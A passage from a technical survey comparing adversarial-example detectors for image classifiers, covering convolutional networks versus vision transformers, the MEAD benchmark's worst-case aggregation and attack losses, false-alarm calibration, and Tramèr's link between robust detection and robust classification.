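| MD, Square | 85% → 10% | 8% → 8% |
| MD, patch | 90% → 22% | 9% → 8% |

Feature squeezing caught about as many attacks as before but raised more than four times as many false alarms. FourierNet's output probably changes more when the detector smooths a clean image, which pushes many clean images over the old threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more attacks.

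MD failed in the opposite way. Its false-positive rate stayed steady, but it detected far fewer attacks. The steady rate suggests that MD was still using features from the ResNet-18. If so, its results should be grouped with those for images made with a different classifier.

Kaul and colleagues' prime-rounding detector had an accuracy of 87% to 98% in the FourierNet test. They also tried it on attacks against two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen, using features from CLIP. Its AUROC was 0.99 in 14 of 18 tests, but its accuracy was only 83% to 91%. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.99 allows an accuracy of 95% at the best threshold. The detector probably still ranked the images well but used a poorly chosen threshold.

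A4D needs no refitting, but its AUROC varies with the classifier used to make the attack. In tests by Krakover and colleagues, it was about 0.05 lower for FGSM images made with a ResNet-34 than with a WideResNet. Transformers pose no special problem for A4D, since its only low scores with DeiT-Small were on CW and DeepFool, and the kind of noise those attacks add seems to be the cause.

### Refitting for other convolutional networks

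Yun and colleagues refitted RLT and its two components for four small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. These are the average AUROCs over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack:

| Classifier | RT | LT | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.994 | 0.913 | 0.990 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.986 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| RepVGG | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.973 |

RLT carries over well, but the better of its two components depends on the classifier. LT beats RT on the ResNet-18, while RT is better on the other three classifiers. RLT has the highest average only on RepVGG, but it is within 0.005 of the best on the rest. Combining the components is therefore mainly useful when the user doesn't know in advance which one suits the classifier.

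Adversarial training makes a much bigger difference. When Zhang and colleagues refitted KD, LID and MD for an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the detectors scored low on several other attacks as well as FGSM. Over the ten attacks they ran on both this classifier and the ordinary WideResNet, KD's average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.68, LID's from 0.91 to 0.76 and MD's from 0.99 to 0.76. EPS-AD scored at least 0.995 on all ten. The adversarially trained classifier is also much larger, so its training may not explain the whole drop.

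KD did much better on the l2 attacks against this classifier, with 0.83 on l2 PGD compared with 0.59 on ordinary PGD. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the norm made almost no difference to KD. The training may have covered only l-infinity attacks, which would make the classifier easier to fool with l2 attacks and give KD more to detect.

Even detectors that don't use the classifier did worse on attacks against the hardened classifier when the perturbations were small. At a budget of 2/255, S-N's AUROC on TIM fell from 0.960 with the ordinary classifier to 0.847 with the hardened one, and EPS-AD's fell from 0.975 to 0.941. The gradients of hardened classifiers tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a diffusion model may score the noise as more natural.

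### What is different inside a transformer

Each layer of a convolutional network produces one map per filter, showing where in the image that filter responded. The maps usually get smaller in deeper layers. At the end, the network averages each map over all positions, a step called spatial pooling, and classifies the image from the averages. Detectors such as MD can average the maps at every layer to get a short list of numbers.

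The transformer ViT-B/16 splits a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a classification (CLS) token, which gathers information from the patches. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, and in each block attention maps set how much information every token takes from every other token. The model then predicts the label from the final CLS token alone.

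The transformer does not pool spatially between blocks, so every block outputs 197 × 768, or 151,296, numbers. A detector designed for convolutional layers needs a new way to summarise them. The CLS token is short, but in early blocks it may not contain much information about the image. The average over the patch tokens is also short, but it can hide a local change. If an attack shifts 4 of 196 patch tokens by 1 unit each, the average moves by only 0.02.

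Yun and colleagues kept more detail when they adapted RLT to ViT-B/16. They used the last block's output to reconstruct the outputs of earlier blocks. They split the output of each of the other 11 blocks into six parts and trained one network per part to reconstruct a summary of it. They also averaged the initial patch features into 14 vertical strips, with one network per strip. The 80 networks together have about a third as many parameters as the transformer. Yun and colleagues don't compare this layout with simpler ones, so it is unclear how much the details matter.

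### Older detectors on transformers

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and ran the same twelve attacks on ImageNet. They left out KD, MD and LiBRe because of the transformer's structure. LID's AUROC fell on all twelve attacks, from an average of 0.94 to 0.89. EPS-AD's AUROC stayed above 0.999 on eleven attacks but dropped from 1.000 to 0.961 on TIM.

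S-N's AUROC hardly changed on ordinary FGSM (0.983 to 0.979) but fell from 0.883 to 0.767 on the l2 version, where EPS-N's also fell by 0.12. Ordinary FGSM changes each pixel by the same amount whatever the classifier, but the l2 version changes pixels in proportion to the gradient, whose component sizes may be distributed differently in a transformer. A detector that doesn't use the classifier can therefore still have a different AUROC when the classifier changes, because the classifier affects the attack.

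Kaul and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, using six attacks. AUROC differed between the two by at most 0.03 for EPS-AD and 0.02 for their own prime-rounding method. The older detectors were less stable. MD fell from 0.93 to 0.47 on the patch attack but rose from 0.61 to 0.88 on AdvAD, and BEYOND rose from 0.55 to 0.94 on AdvAD. The changes in MD are hard to trust because some of its other figures in the paper contradict each other. Kaul and colleagues also describe the two classifiers as the models that generated the attacks, so the comparison may partly measure transfer between classifiers instead of refitting.

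### ViTGuard, a detector built for transformers

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial images by comparing the classifier's attention maps and CLS token for the original image x with those for a reconstructed copy, x_r. To make x_r, it hides a random half of the image's patches and fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to reconstruct missing patches from the visible ones.

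One version compares attention. A token's value in one block already mixes information from several patches, so a single attention map doesn't show how much each patch contributed. ViTGuard therefore combines the maps of all the blocks so far:

A_l = 0.5 · W_l + 0.5 · I

R_l = A_l · R_(l−1)

W_l is the attention map of block l, and the identity matrix I accounts for the part of each token that skips the attention step. The CLS token's row of R_l, a(x), estimates how much each patch contributes to the CLS token. The score is the distance ‖a(x) − a(x_r)‖₂. If three patches have weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before the repair and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) after it, the score is 0.51. For a clean image whose weights change only to (0.65, 0.22, 0.13), the score is 0.06.

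The other version measures the distance between the two CLS tokens at the same block. Neither version trains on adversarial images, but Sun and colleagues chose the block by its AUROC on FGSM. They chose the last block for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the second for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 images in 200 classes. FGSM was a poor guide, because on Tiny-ImageNet nearly every block detected it equally well. For CW, the early blocks were better and the second was best, so the usual practice of using a network's last layers doesn't always suit a transformer.

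The table shows AUROCs for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. The last row gives RLT's results, which come from Yun and colleagues. KD is combined with an uncertainty score. MSCN uses only pixel statistics, and the GAN detector repairs the image with a generative network and compares the classifier's outputs before and after the repair. The SGM attack uses a ResNet-18 to make images that also fool the transformer, and Patch-Fool changes 4 of the 196 patches without limiting the size of the change.

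| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | SGM | Patch-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD with uncertainty | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.731 |
| LID | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.742 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.970 | 0.658 | 0.796 |
| MSCN | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.998 | 0.556 |
| GAN | 0.759 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| ViTGuard, attention | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
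| ViTGuard, CLS token | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| RLT | 0.951 | 0.907 | 1.000 | – | – |

ViTGuard is the only detector here with AUROCs above 0.9 on all five attacks. Each of the others is clearly weak against at least one attack, except RLT, which has results for only three.

On the transformer, Yun and colleagues compare RLT only with LID. Their LID figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 exactly match those in Sun and colleagues' ViTGuard paper on all three attacks, so they probably took them from there. They left out ViTGuard's results, which are better than RLT's on FGSM and PGD. On CIFAR-100, RLT's AUROC on PGD was 0.845, while both versions of ViTGuard scored at least 0.979. RLT also did worse on PGD with the transformer than with the ResNet-110, where it scored at least 0.986 on CIFAR-10 at a smaller budget.

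The SGM images were also made with a different classifier. LID scored 0.13 lower on SGM than on PGD, even though Sun and colleagues trained it on the same attack they tested. They counted only successful attacks, so failed attacks can't explain the drop. KD with uncertainty scored 0.13 higher on SGM than on PGD, so transferred images aren't harder for every detector that uses the classifier.

### Do transformers make older detectors worse?

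Sun and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for convolutional networks perform much worse on transformers. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't run the same detectors on a convolutional network. In their tests on transformers, LID has an AUROC of 0.829 on PGD, which is between the 0.680 and 0.916 that Yun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues list for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

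Some of the low scores may instead come from the detectors' settings. For KD, Sun and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.26 from earlier work, which may not suit a transformer's features. For feature squeezing, they smoothed the images over 2-by-2-pixel areas. The transformer requires CIFAR-10 images enlarged to seven times their original width, and smoothing over such small areas may hardly change them.

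They also exclude ML-LOO, a detector that masks one input value at a time, because a 224 by 224 image has too many values. A convolutional network with the same input would have the same problem. Their objection to another detector, NIC, is about architecture, because NIC looks for unstable activations within and between convolutional layers, and a transformer isn't built from such layers.

There is better evidence that using a transformer's internals helps detection. On Tiny-ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept ViTGuard's masked autoencoder but replaced its detection score. On PGD, the error in the reconstructed image gave an AUROC of 0.899 and the change in the classifier's output gave at most 0.897, while ViTGuard's CLS-token score gave 1.000. All three scores used the same reconstructed images, so the difference comes from what the detector measures.

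ViTGuard itself doesn't carry over equally well to every transformer. Sun and colleagues also tested it on DeiT and on CaiT, which introduces the CLS token only in its later layers:

| Version and attack | ViT-B/16 | DeiT | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, PGD | 0.995 | 0.973 | 0.790 |
| Attention, CW | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.723 |
| Attention, Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.896 | 0.687 |
| CLS token, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
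| CLS token, CW | 0.989 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CLS token, Patch-Fool | 0.780 | 0.998 | 0.901 |

The attention version loses up to 0.31 AUROC, so switching from one transformer to another can matter as much as switching from a convolutional network to a transformer. The CLS version's AUROC varies less, but it can't work as designed on transformers without a CLS token, such as Swin.

### What a clean test of architecture would need

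To test whether transformers are harder to protect, researchers would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same images with the same recipe. The two should be about equally accurate on clean images, and the attacks should fool them equally often. The test should use only photographs on which the attack fooled both. Researchers would also have to train each design several times, because two networks of the same design may give different AUROCs by chance.

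None of these comparisons does all of this. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset, attacks and budget for the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, but they used classifiers trained in different ways and don't report how often the attacks succeeded. Yun and colleagues used a different budget for the transformer than for their convolutional networks.

Sun and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by running their detectors on two transformers fine-tuned in the same way, ViT-B/16 and a version with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the two were 95.4% and 96.3% accurate, and PGD reduced both to about 0.1%. With the larger patches, LID's AUROC on PGD fell from 0.829 to 0.782 on CIFAR-10, from 0.813 to 0.755 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.831 to 0.747 on Tiny-ImageNet. The AUROC of ViTGuard's attention version fell by at most 0.012.

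Some of the figures for the larger patches are unreliable. For MSCN and one other detector, eight of the nine CIFAR-100 results are identical to those for CIFAR-10, which is probably a copying error. LID's figures don't have this problem. Patch size alone may change a detector's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, although with only one network of each kind, chance differences between training runs could explain part of LID's drop.

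## How should results on many attacks become one verdict?

A detector tested on a dozen attacks has a dozen AUROCs, and a reader who wants to choose a detector has to turn them into one verdict. There are four common rules:

- the mean AUROC over the attacks;
- the lowest AUROC on any attack;
- one AUROC for the images of all attacks pooled together;
- one AUROC for the worst case on each image, where an attacked photograph counts as detected only if the detector flags every adversarial version of it.

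A tiny test is enough to make them disagree. Suppose two attacks alter the same four photographs, and four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7:

| Photograph | Score after attack A | Score after attack B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.6875 |

The mean AUROC is 0.844 and the lowest is 0.8125. The per-image worst case is 0.6875, below the AUROC for either attack, because the detector does badly on photograph 4 after attack A and on photograph 1 after attack B.

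Pooling also gives 0.844. If one detector produced all the scores and the clean images are the same for every attack, each pair of a clean and an adversarial image in the pool comes from one of the separate tests. The pooled AUROC is then the mean of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images from each attack. Pooling matters more once someone picks a threshold. With twelve attacks of equal size, a threshold that catches 95% of the pooled adversarial images can still miss 60% of the images from one attack.

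The gap between the mean and the worst case grows with the number of attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the images from each of twelve attacks. If its misses are independent, it catches all twelve versions of a photograph only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. If it always misses the same photographs, the figure is 95%. If it never misses the same photograph twice, the figure is 40%. We can't tell from the twelve rates which of these is true.

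Each rule fits a different attacker. The mean fits one who picks an attack at random, and the lowest AUROC fits one who knows which attack the detector handles worst. The per-image worst case fits one who makes every version of a picture and can tell which will evade the detector. An attacker who sends all twelve versions will also get one through, but the detector may flag the other eleven.

Chance also tends to push the lowest measured AUROC below the true value. If the true AUROC is 0.95 for all twelve attacks, and each test uses its own 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, the lowest of the twelve results will be about 0.938 on average. Adding attacks can lower this minimum but never raise it, so minima over lists of different lengths are not comparable.

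### How MEAD counts a detection

MEAD, the benchmark that Granese and colleagues published in 2022, uses the per-image worst case. For each clean photograph, norm and budget, it works as follows:

1. Run every attack in the group on the photograph.
2. Discard the versions that don't fool the classifier.
3. Count a true positive if the detector flags all the remaining versions, and a false negative if it misses at least one.
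4. Count false positives on the clean photographs in the usual way.

A detector flags all successful versions of an attacked photograph exactly when it flags the one with the lowest score. The MEAD AUROC is therefore an ordinary AUROC in which each attacked photograph has one score, the lowest among those versions.

Anyone who reimplements the rule should follow the description in the text, because the printed formula for a true positive requires every attack to fool the classifier. If one attack on a photograph failed and the detector flagged all the others, the photograph would be a true positive under the text's description but neither a true positive nor a false negative under the formula.

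### Four losses

Most attacks in the usual tables raise the cross-entropy. MEAD runs PGD, BIM and FGSM with four different losses. Writing p_c(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to class c, x for the original, x′ for the altered image and y for the correct class, they are:

cross-entropy: −ln p_y(x′)

KL divergence: sum over c of p_c(x) · ln( p_c(x) / p_c(x′) )

Fisher-Rao distance: 2 · arccos( sum over c of √( p_c(x) · p_c(x′) ) )

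Gini impurity: 1 − √( sum over c of p_c(x′)² )

KL and Fisher-Rao measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output for the original. Gini ignores both the original and the correct label, and measures only how unsure the classifier is. Take an original with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), where the first class is correct, and two possible results of an attack:

| Loss | Confident mistake (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | Unsure mistake (0.34, 0.36, 0.30) |
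|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 1.08 |
| KL | 2.46 | 0.69 |
| Fisher-Rao | 2.15 | 1.25 |
| Gini | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Attacks that maximize cross-entropy, KL or Fisher-Rao loss push the classifier toward confident mistakes, while those that maximize Gini loss push it toward uncertain ones. Gini attacks therefore leave images near the decision boundary, sometimes on the correct side. On CIFAR-10, at the largest l1 budget, PGD fooled the classifier on 95% of images with cross-entropy, 70% with Gini, 62% with KL and 54% with Fisher-Rao.

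Granese and colleagues showed why this matters with a toy problem of two overlapping clouds of points. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those attacks and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. A detector trained on both was 79.8% accurate on Gini attacks and 66.3% accurate on cross-entropy attacks.

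### Grouping by norm and budget

Each MEAD group has one norm and one budget. On CIFAR-10 there are 24 groups of very unequal size:

| Norm | Groups | Attacks in each group |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 7 | 4 (PGD with each loss) |
| l2 | 7 | 4 (PGD with each loss) |
| l2 | 3 | 1 (CW, DeepFool or HopSkipJump) |
| l-infinity | 6 | 12 or 13 (PGD, BIM and FGSM with each loss, plus Square or CW at one budget each) |
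| None | 1 | 1 (shifting and rotating the picture) |

HopSkipJump is an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. The six l-infinity budgets run from 0.03125, almost exactly the common budget of 8/255, to 0.5, half the range of pixel values. Five of them are at least twice the common budget.

### What MEAD found on CIFAR-10

The benchmark covers five detectors. LID, KD (combined with an uncertainty score) and feature squeezing appeared in earlier sections. NSS (natural scene statistics) trains a classifier on pixel statistics that perturbations tend to disturb. MagNet trains autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input, on clean images. It then checks how well they reproduce a new image and whether the classifier's output differs between the image and the copy.

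These are the AUROCs under the worst-case rule, averaged over the groups for each norm. The last column shows the overall average when PGD, BIM and FGSM use only the cross-entropy loss.

| Detector | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | No norm | Average | Average, cross-entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.719 | 0.885 | 0.718 | 0.754 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.527 | 0.627 | 0.664 | 0.790 |
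| MagNet | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.646 | 0.653 |
| LID | 0.508 | 0.635 | 0.538 | 0.880 | 0.640 | 0.768 |
| KD with uncertainty | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.368 | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.680 |

The best detector, NSS, averages only 0.718. On MNIST the results were better, with 0.934 for MagNet and 0.907 for NSS.

The extra losses change the ranking. Feature squeezing is first and NSS third with cross-entropy alone, but NSS is first with all four losses. LID drops by 0.13 and moves from second place to fourth.

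The worst-case rule explains little of NSS's low score, though, because its average was already 0.754 with one loss. Granese and colleagues trained NSS, LID and KD once, on PGD images under the l-infinity norm at 0.03125, and tested them on everything else, so most of the attacks were unseen and many had a different norm. The worst-case average of 0.718 is not comparable with the AUROCs above 0.9 in tables where each detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on.

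MEAD also averages its results, so the verdict still depends on the weights. The overall average weights each norm equally, and the single attack that shifts and rotates images gets a quarter of the weight. Without that attack, feature squeezing averages 0.677 and NSS 0.663. Feature squeezing also leads, by 0.690 to 0.667, if all 24 groups count equally.

### Why feature squeezing fell under l1 attacks

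Feature squeezing's AUROC under l1 attacks was about 0.93 when the attacks used the cross-entropy, KL or Fisher-Rao loss, but 0.735 when they used the Gini loss. MEAD's rule, which combines the attacks, gave 0.754. The Gini loss therefore accounts for the whole drop from 0.93, and combining attacks did not lower the AUROC further.

This fits feature squeezing's score, which is the change in the classifier's output after squeezing. If squeezing restores the original output in the example above, the total change is 1.70 for the confident mistake and 1.12 for the unsure one.

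The worst case, at 0.754, is better than Gini alone, at 0.735, because the success filter gives the two tests different sets of photographs. On a fixed set this couldn't happen, since the lowest of several scores is never above any one of them. When the Gini version of a photograph fails to fool the classifier, the filter removes the photograph from the Gini test but keeps it in the worst-case test if another version succeeded. Feature squeezing detects those other versions easily, which raises its worst-case score.

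The success rates at the largest l1 budget give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Of 100 photographs, about 70 have a successful Gini version, with an AUROC of 0.714. Another 25 have a successful version only with cross-entropy. If their AUROC is 0.99, the combined AUROC is about 0.79. The reported worst case was 0.746, below this estimate but still above the Gini result.

LID's AUROC fell for a different reason. At the same budget, it was between 0.838 and 0.933 for each loss but 0.549 in the worst case, so LID must have missed different photographs with different losses. Even so, 0.549 is too low to be consistent with the published rates. If every miss were on a different photograph, LID would rank at most 37 of at least 95 photographs in the wrong order relative to a random clean image, and its AUROC would be at least 0.61. LID's scores depend on the batch of known images it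 uses for comparison, so they may have differed between the tests.

### Larger groups are harder by construction

Adding an attack to a group gives the detector another chance to miss and can never turn a miss into a detection. Larger groups are therefore generally harder: a group of 12 or 13 attacks is harder than a group of four, which is harder than a single attack. The filter complicates this slightly, because a new attack can also add photographs that no other attack could use.

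Granese and colleagues found l-infinity attacks the hardest to detect and gave this as the reason. Their comparison between norms is therefore weak evidence about the norms themselves. A fairer comparison would run the same number of attacks, with the same algorithms and losses, in every group.

### The minimax follow-up

A year later, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, proposed a defence for this setting. They trained four small networks on PGD images, one for each loss. Each network sees only the classifier's raw outputs and returns a probability q_k that the image is adversarial. For every new image, the method looks for the combined probability q that is closest to all four in the worst case:

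minimise over q: the largest value over k of KL(q_k ‖ q)

The solution is a weighted average of the four probabilities, with weights recomputed for each image. Because each network returns only one probability, the exact solution depends only on the lowest and highest. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, it is 0.5, while the plain average is 0.375. A single high probability therefore counts for more than it would in a plain average, but a single confident "clean" verdict still lowers the result.

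The combined detector averages 0.810 on CIFAR-10 under MEAD's own weighting, compared with 0.718 for NSS. Part of this lead comes from the training budget. Granese and colleagues trained the four networks on images with a budget of 0.125 and NSS on images with a budget of 0.03125. In their additional tables, the combined detector's average falls to 0.749 when all the detectors train at 0.03125, and NSS stays at 0.718 when all train at 0.125.

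The 2023 paper also lists AUROCs for single attacks, so the aggregation rules can be compared on real results. These are for two l-infinity groups:

| Detector and group | Mean | Lowest | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS, 12 attacks at 0.03125 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.830 |
| Combined, 12 attacks at 0.03125 | 0.952 | 0.892 | 0.823 |
| NSS, 13 attacks at 0.125 | 0.927 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Combined, 13 attacks at 0.125 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.889 |

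At a budget of 0.03125, the combined detector leads on mean and lowest AUROC, while NSS leads on the worst case by only 0.007. At 0.125, NSS scores at least 0.993 on twelve attacks but 0.094 on Square. Its mean is still slightly higher than at the smaller budget, so the means alone don't show that NSS rates Square images as less adversarial than clean ones.

The worst-case figure of 0.094 is probably too low. MEAD's success counts imply that Square fooled the classifier on only about 36% of the photographs at this budget. For the other photographs, only the remaining versions should have counted. NSS detects those well, so the AUROC should have been about 0.6. The tests may have included the failed Square images.

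The method can take in further detectors without retraining the rest. Adding NSS as a fifth detector raised the combined AUROC at 0.03125 from 0.823 to 0.899. On the l2 version of CW, adding feature squeezing to the four networks raised it from 0.534 to 0.864. Combining detectors is slower, however. Scoring the largest group took about 21 minutes, compared with 4 for NSS.

MEAD's rule reappears in Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, which develops the same defence. "Zero-shot" here means that combining the detectors takes no new data, although the four networks still trained on attacks. The new part is a bound for an attack that none of them trained on:

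error on the new attack ≤ error on the known attacks + d + disagreement

The last term covers images that the two settings label differently. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and the new noise give to any set of images, so it lies between 0 and 2. With an error of 5%, a distance of 0.2 and no disagreement over labels, the bound is 25%. At a distance of 1 or more, the bound is at least 100%, so it is informative only for new attacks that closely resemble old ones. Square's patches look nothing like PGD's noise, so the distance between those two is probably close to 2.

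### When one threshold can serve all attacks

A detector in use has one threshold, set without knowing which attack will come. Its false-positive rate depends only on the scores of clean images, so if the score function and those images stay fixed, a threshold that flags 5% of them does so whatever the attack. Each attack then has its own true-positive rate at that threshold, and these rates can be compared directly.

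The FPR at 95% TPR uses a separate threshold for each attack, so a row of these figures describes a detector whose owner resets the threshold whenever the attack changes.

Researchers also cannot safely assume a shared threshold when they refit the detector for every attack, as Zhang and colleagues did with KD, LID and MD in their main tables. The row labelled "LID" then covers twelve detectors, each with its own score function. A score of 0.7 from the detector fitted on PGD may not mean the same as 0.7 from the one fitted on CW. Pooling their scores mixes scales, so the pooled AUROC no longer has to equal the weighted mean.

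The owner of such a system could run all twelve detectors and flag an image if any of them does. If each flags 5% of clean images independently, together they flag 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. To keep the total at or below 5% however their false positives overlap, each detector can flag only 0.42% of clean images, which lowers its TPR. A table of separate AUROCs doesn't show the added false positives or the lower TPR.

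### When a high AUROC still misleads

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Among a million images, it catches 950 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and also flags 49,950 clean ones. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. In general, if a share π of the images is adversarial, the share of real alarms is

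π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

These rates belong to a detector that would look excellent in a table. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, they correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. Raising the threshold of the same detector gives:

| FPR | TPR | False alarms per million images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 9,990 | 7.7% |
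| 0.1% | 58% | 999 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 100 | 77% |

This detector has to miss about half of the attacks for most of its alarms to be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work each false alarm creates. Running a second, slower check on 50,000 images may be practical, but having a person review them is not.

NSS had nearly the same worst-case AUROC at l-infinity budgets of 0.03125 (0.830) and 0.5 (0.825), but its FPR at 95% TPR was 55.3% at the smaller budget and 100% at the larger. So at least 5% of the photographs attacked at 0.5 had a version that scored below practically every clean image.

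The FPR at 95% TPR can itself change sharply between perturbation budgets. In the single-attack results of the 2023 paper by Granese and colleagues, NSS had an AUROC of 0.958 and an FPR of 0.6% against FGSM with the Fisher-Rao loss at a budget of 0.3125. At 0.5, the AUROC was 0.849 and the FPR was 100%. Probably about 4% of the adversarial images scored below nearly all clean ones at the smaller budget, and about 15% at the larger. A TPR of 95% lets the detector miss only 5% of adversarial images, so at the larger budget the threshold would have to be low enough to flag nearly all clean images too.

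Reporting the TPR at a few fixed FPRs, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%, avoids the jump and matches how people set thresholds, but it requires many more clean images than most comparisons use. An FPR of 0.1% is half an image out of 500. With 5,000 clean images it is five false positives, and the 95% range for the true rate still runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

### Does the false-positive rate hold in use?

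Someone who sets a threshold for 5% false alarms needs to know whether the rate will stay at 5% on new images. Yun and colleagues use three separate sets of clean images for RLT: one to train its networks, one to convert its two scores into percentiles and one to set the threshold. A detector tends to score its training images as more normal than new clean images, so using them to set the threshold would make it too low and cause extra false alarms.

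With n clean images in the last set and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 5,000 images and a target of 5%, k is 4,751. If future clean images come from the same source, the chance of flagging one is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets. The rate for any single set can be somewhat higher or lower.

The size of the clean set also limits how low the target can go. With 100 images and a target of 0.5%, k is 101, but there are only 100 scores, so the rule sets an infinite threshold and the detector flags nothing. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 clean images.

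Yun and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 5.58% against an intended 5%, with a 95% interval from 4.98% to 6.25%. This interval covers only random variation in the test images, and the choice of calibration images adds about as much uncertainty again. With both included, a gap at least this large would occur in roughly one test in five if the guarantee held, so the result is consistent with it. If the true rate were 5.58%, however, a million clean images would produce 5,800 more false alarms than planned.

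A change in the clean images is a bigger problem. Yun and colleagues found that after severe shifts, the old threshold could flag too many clean images. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the new images don't come from the same source as the calibration set. In five such shifts, resetting the threshold on clean images from the new source brought the share of clean images flagged back to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

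If clean images now score higher, recalibration raises the threshold, and attacks that used to exceed it may pass. Recalibration also requires new images known to be clean, which are hard to collect from a system already under attack. If 1% of the collected images are adversarial and have the highest scores, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean images will exceed the scores of almost all clean images, and the detector will miss many attacks.

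## What do these scores say about an attacker who knows the detector?

An AUROC measured on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will work against an attacker who knows it. Most tables list three to a dozen attacks, all aimed only at the classifier. Such an attacker can choose any image within the perturbation budget, including images that none of the listed attacks would produce.

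### An average over attacks is not a bound

The mean AUROC in a table is an average over a chosen set of attacks. A bound on the detector's performance against any attack would have to cover every image within the perturbation budget, and there are far too many to test. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so for each original image, a test with twelve attacks checks only twelve of up to 10²⁹³¹ possible images.

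A detector's worst score on a list of attacks is only an upper limit on its score against all perturbations, because an attack missing from the list could lower it further. The same limit applies to MEAD's per-image worst case, which also assumes that the attacker is unaware of the detector. For example, NSS would have looked almost perfect in one MEAD group without the Square attack.

### Robust accuracy with detection

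Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and its detector as one system and measures its worst case. The robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet two conditions:

- the system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly;
- for every perturbed version within the budget, the system either labels it correctly or rejects it.

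The first condition stops a system that rejects everything from getting a perfect score. The second lets the system accept perturbed images that it labels correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) explains that adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 label more than half of adversarial images correctly, so it is more reasonable to reject an image for being misclassified than for being altered.

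The measure's weakness is that it doesn't penalize rejecting a perturbed image, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* gives an example on MNIST. A method called CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at an l-infinity budget of 0.4 and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.30% of the test images, at least one change of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget, led CCAT to reject the image. Such a system may also reject images with harmless noise.

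### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that a system with a given robust accuracy with detection at budget ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The new classifier handles an image x̂, which may or may not be perturbed, as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
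2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust at ε on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, it labels x̂ correctly, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image x′ first, but x′ cannot be far from x:

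d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust on x up to ε, so it labels x′ correctly too. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every image on which the original system was robust.

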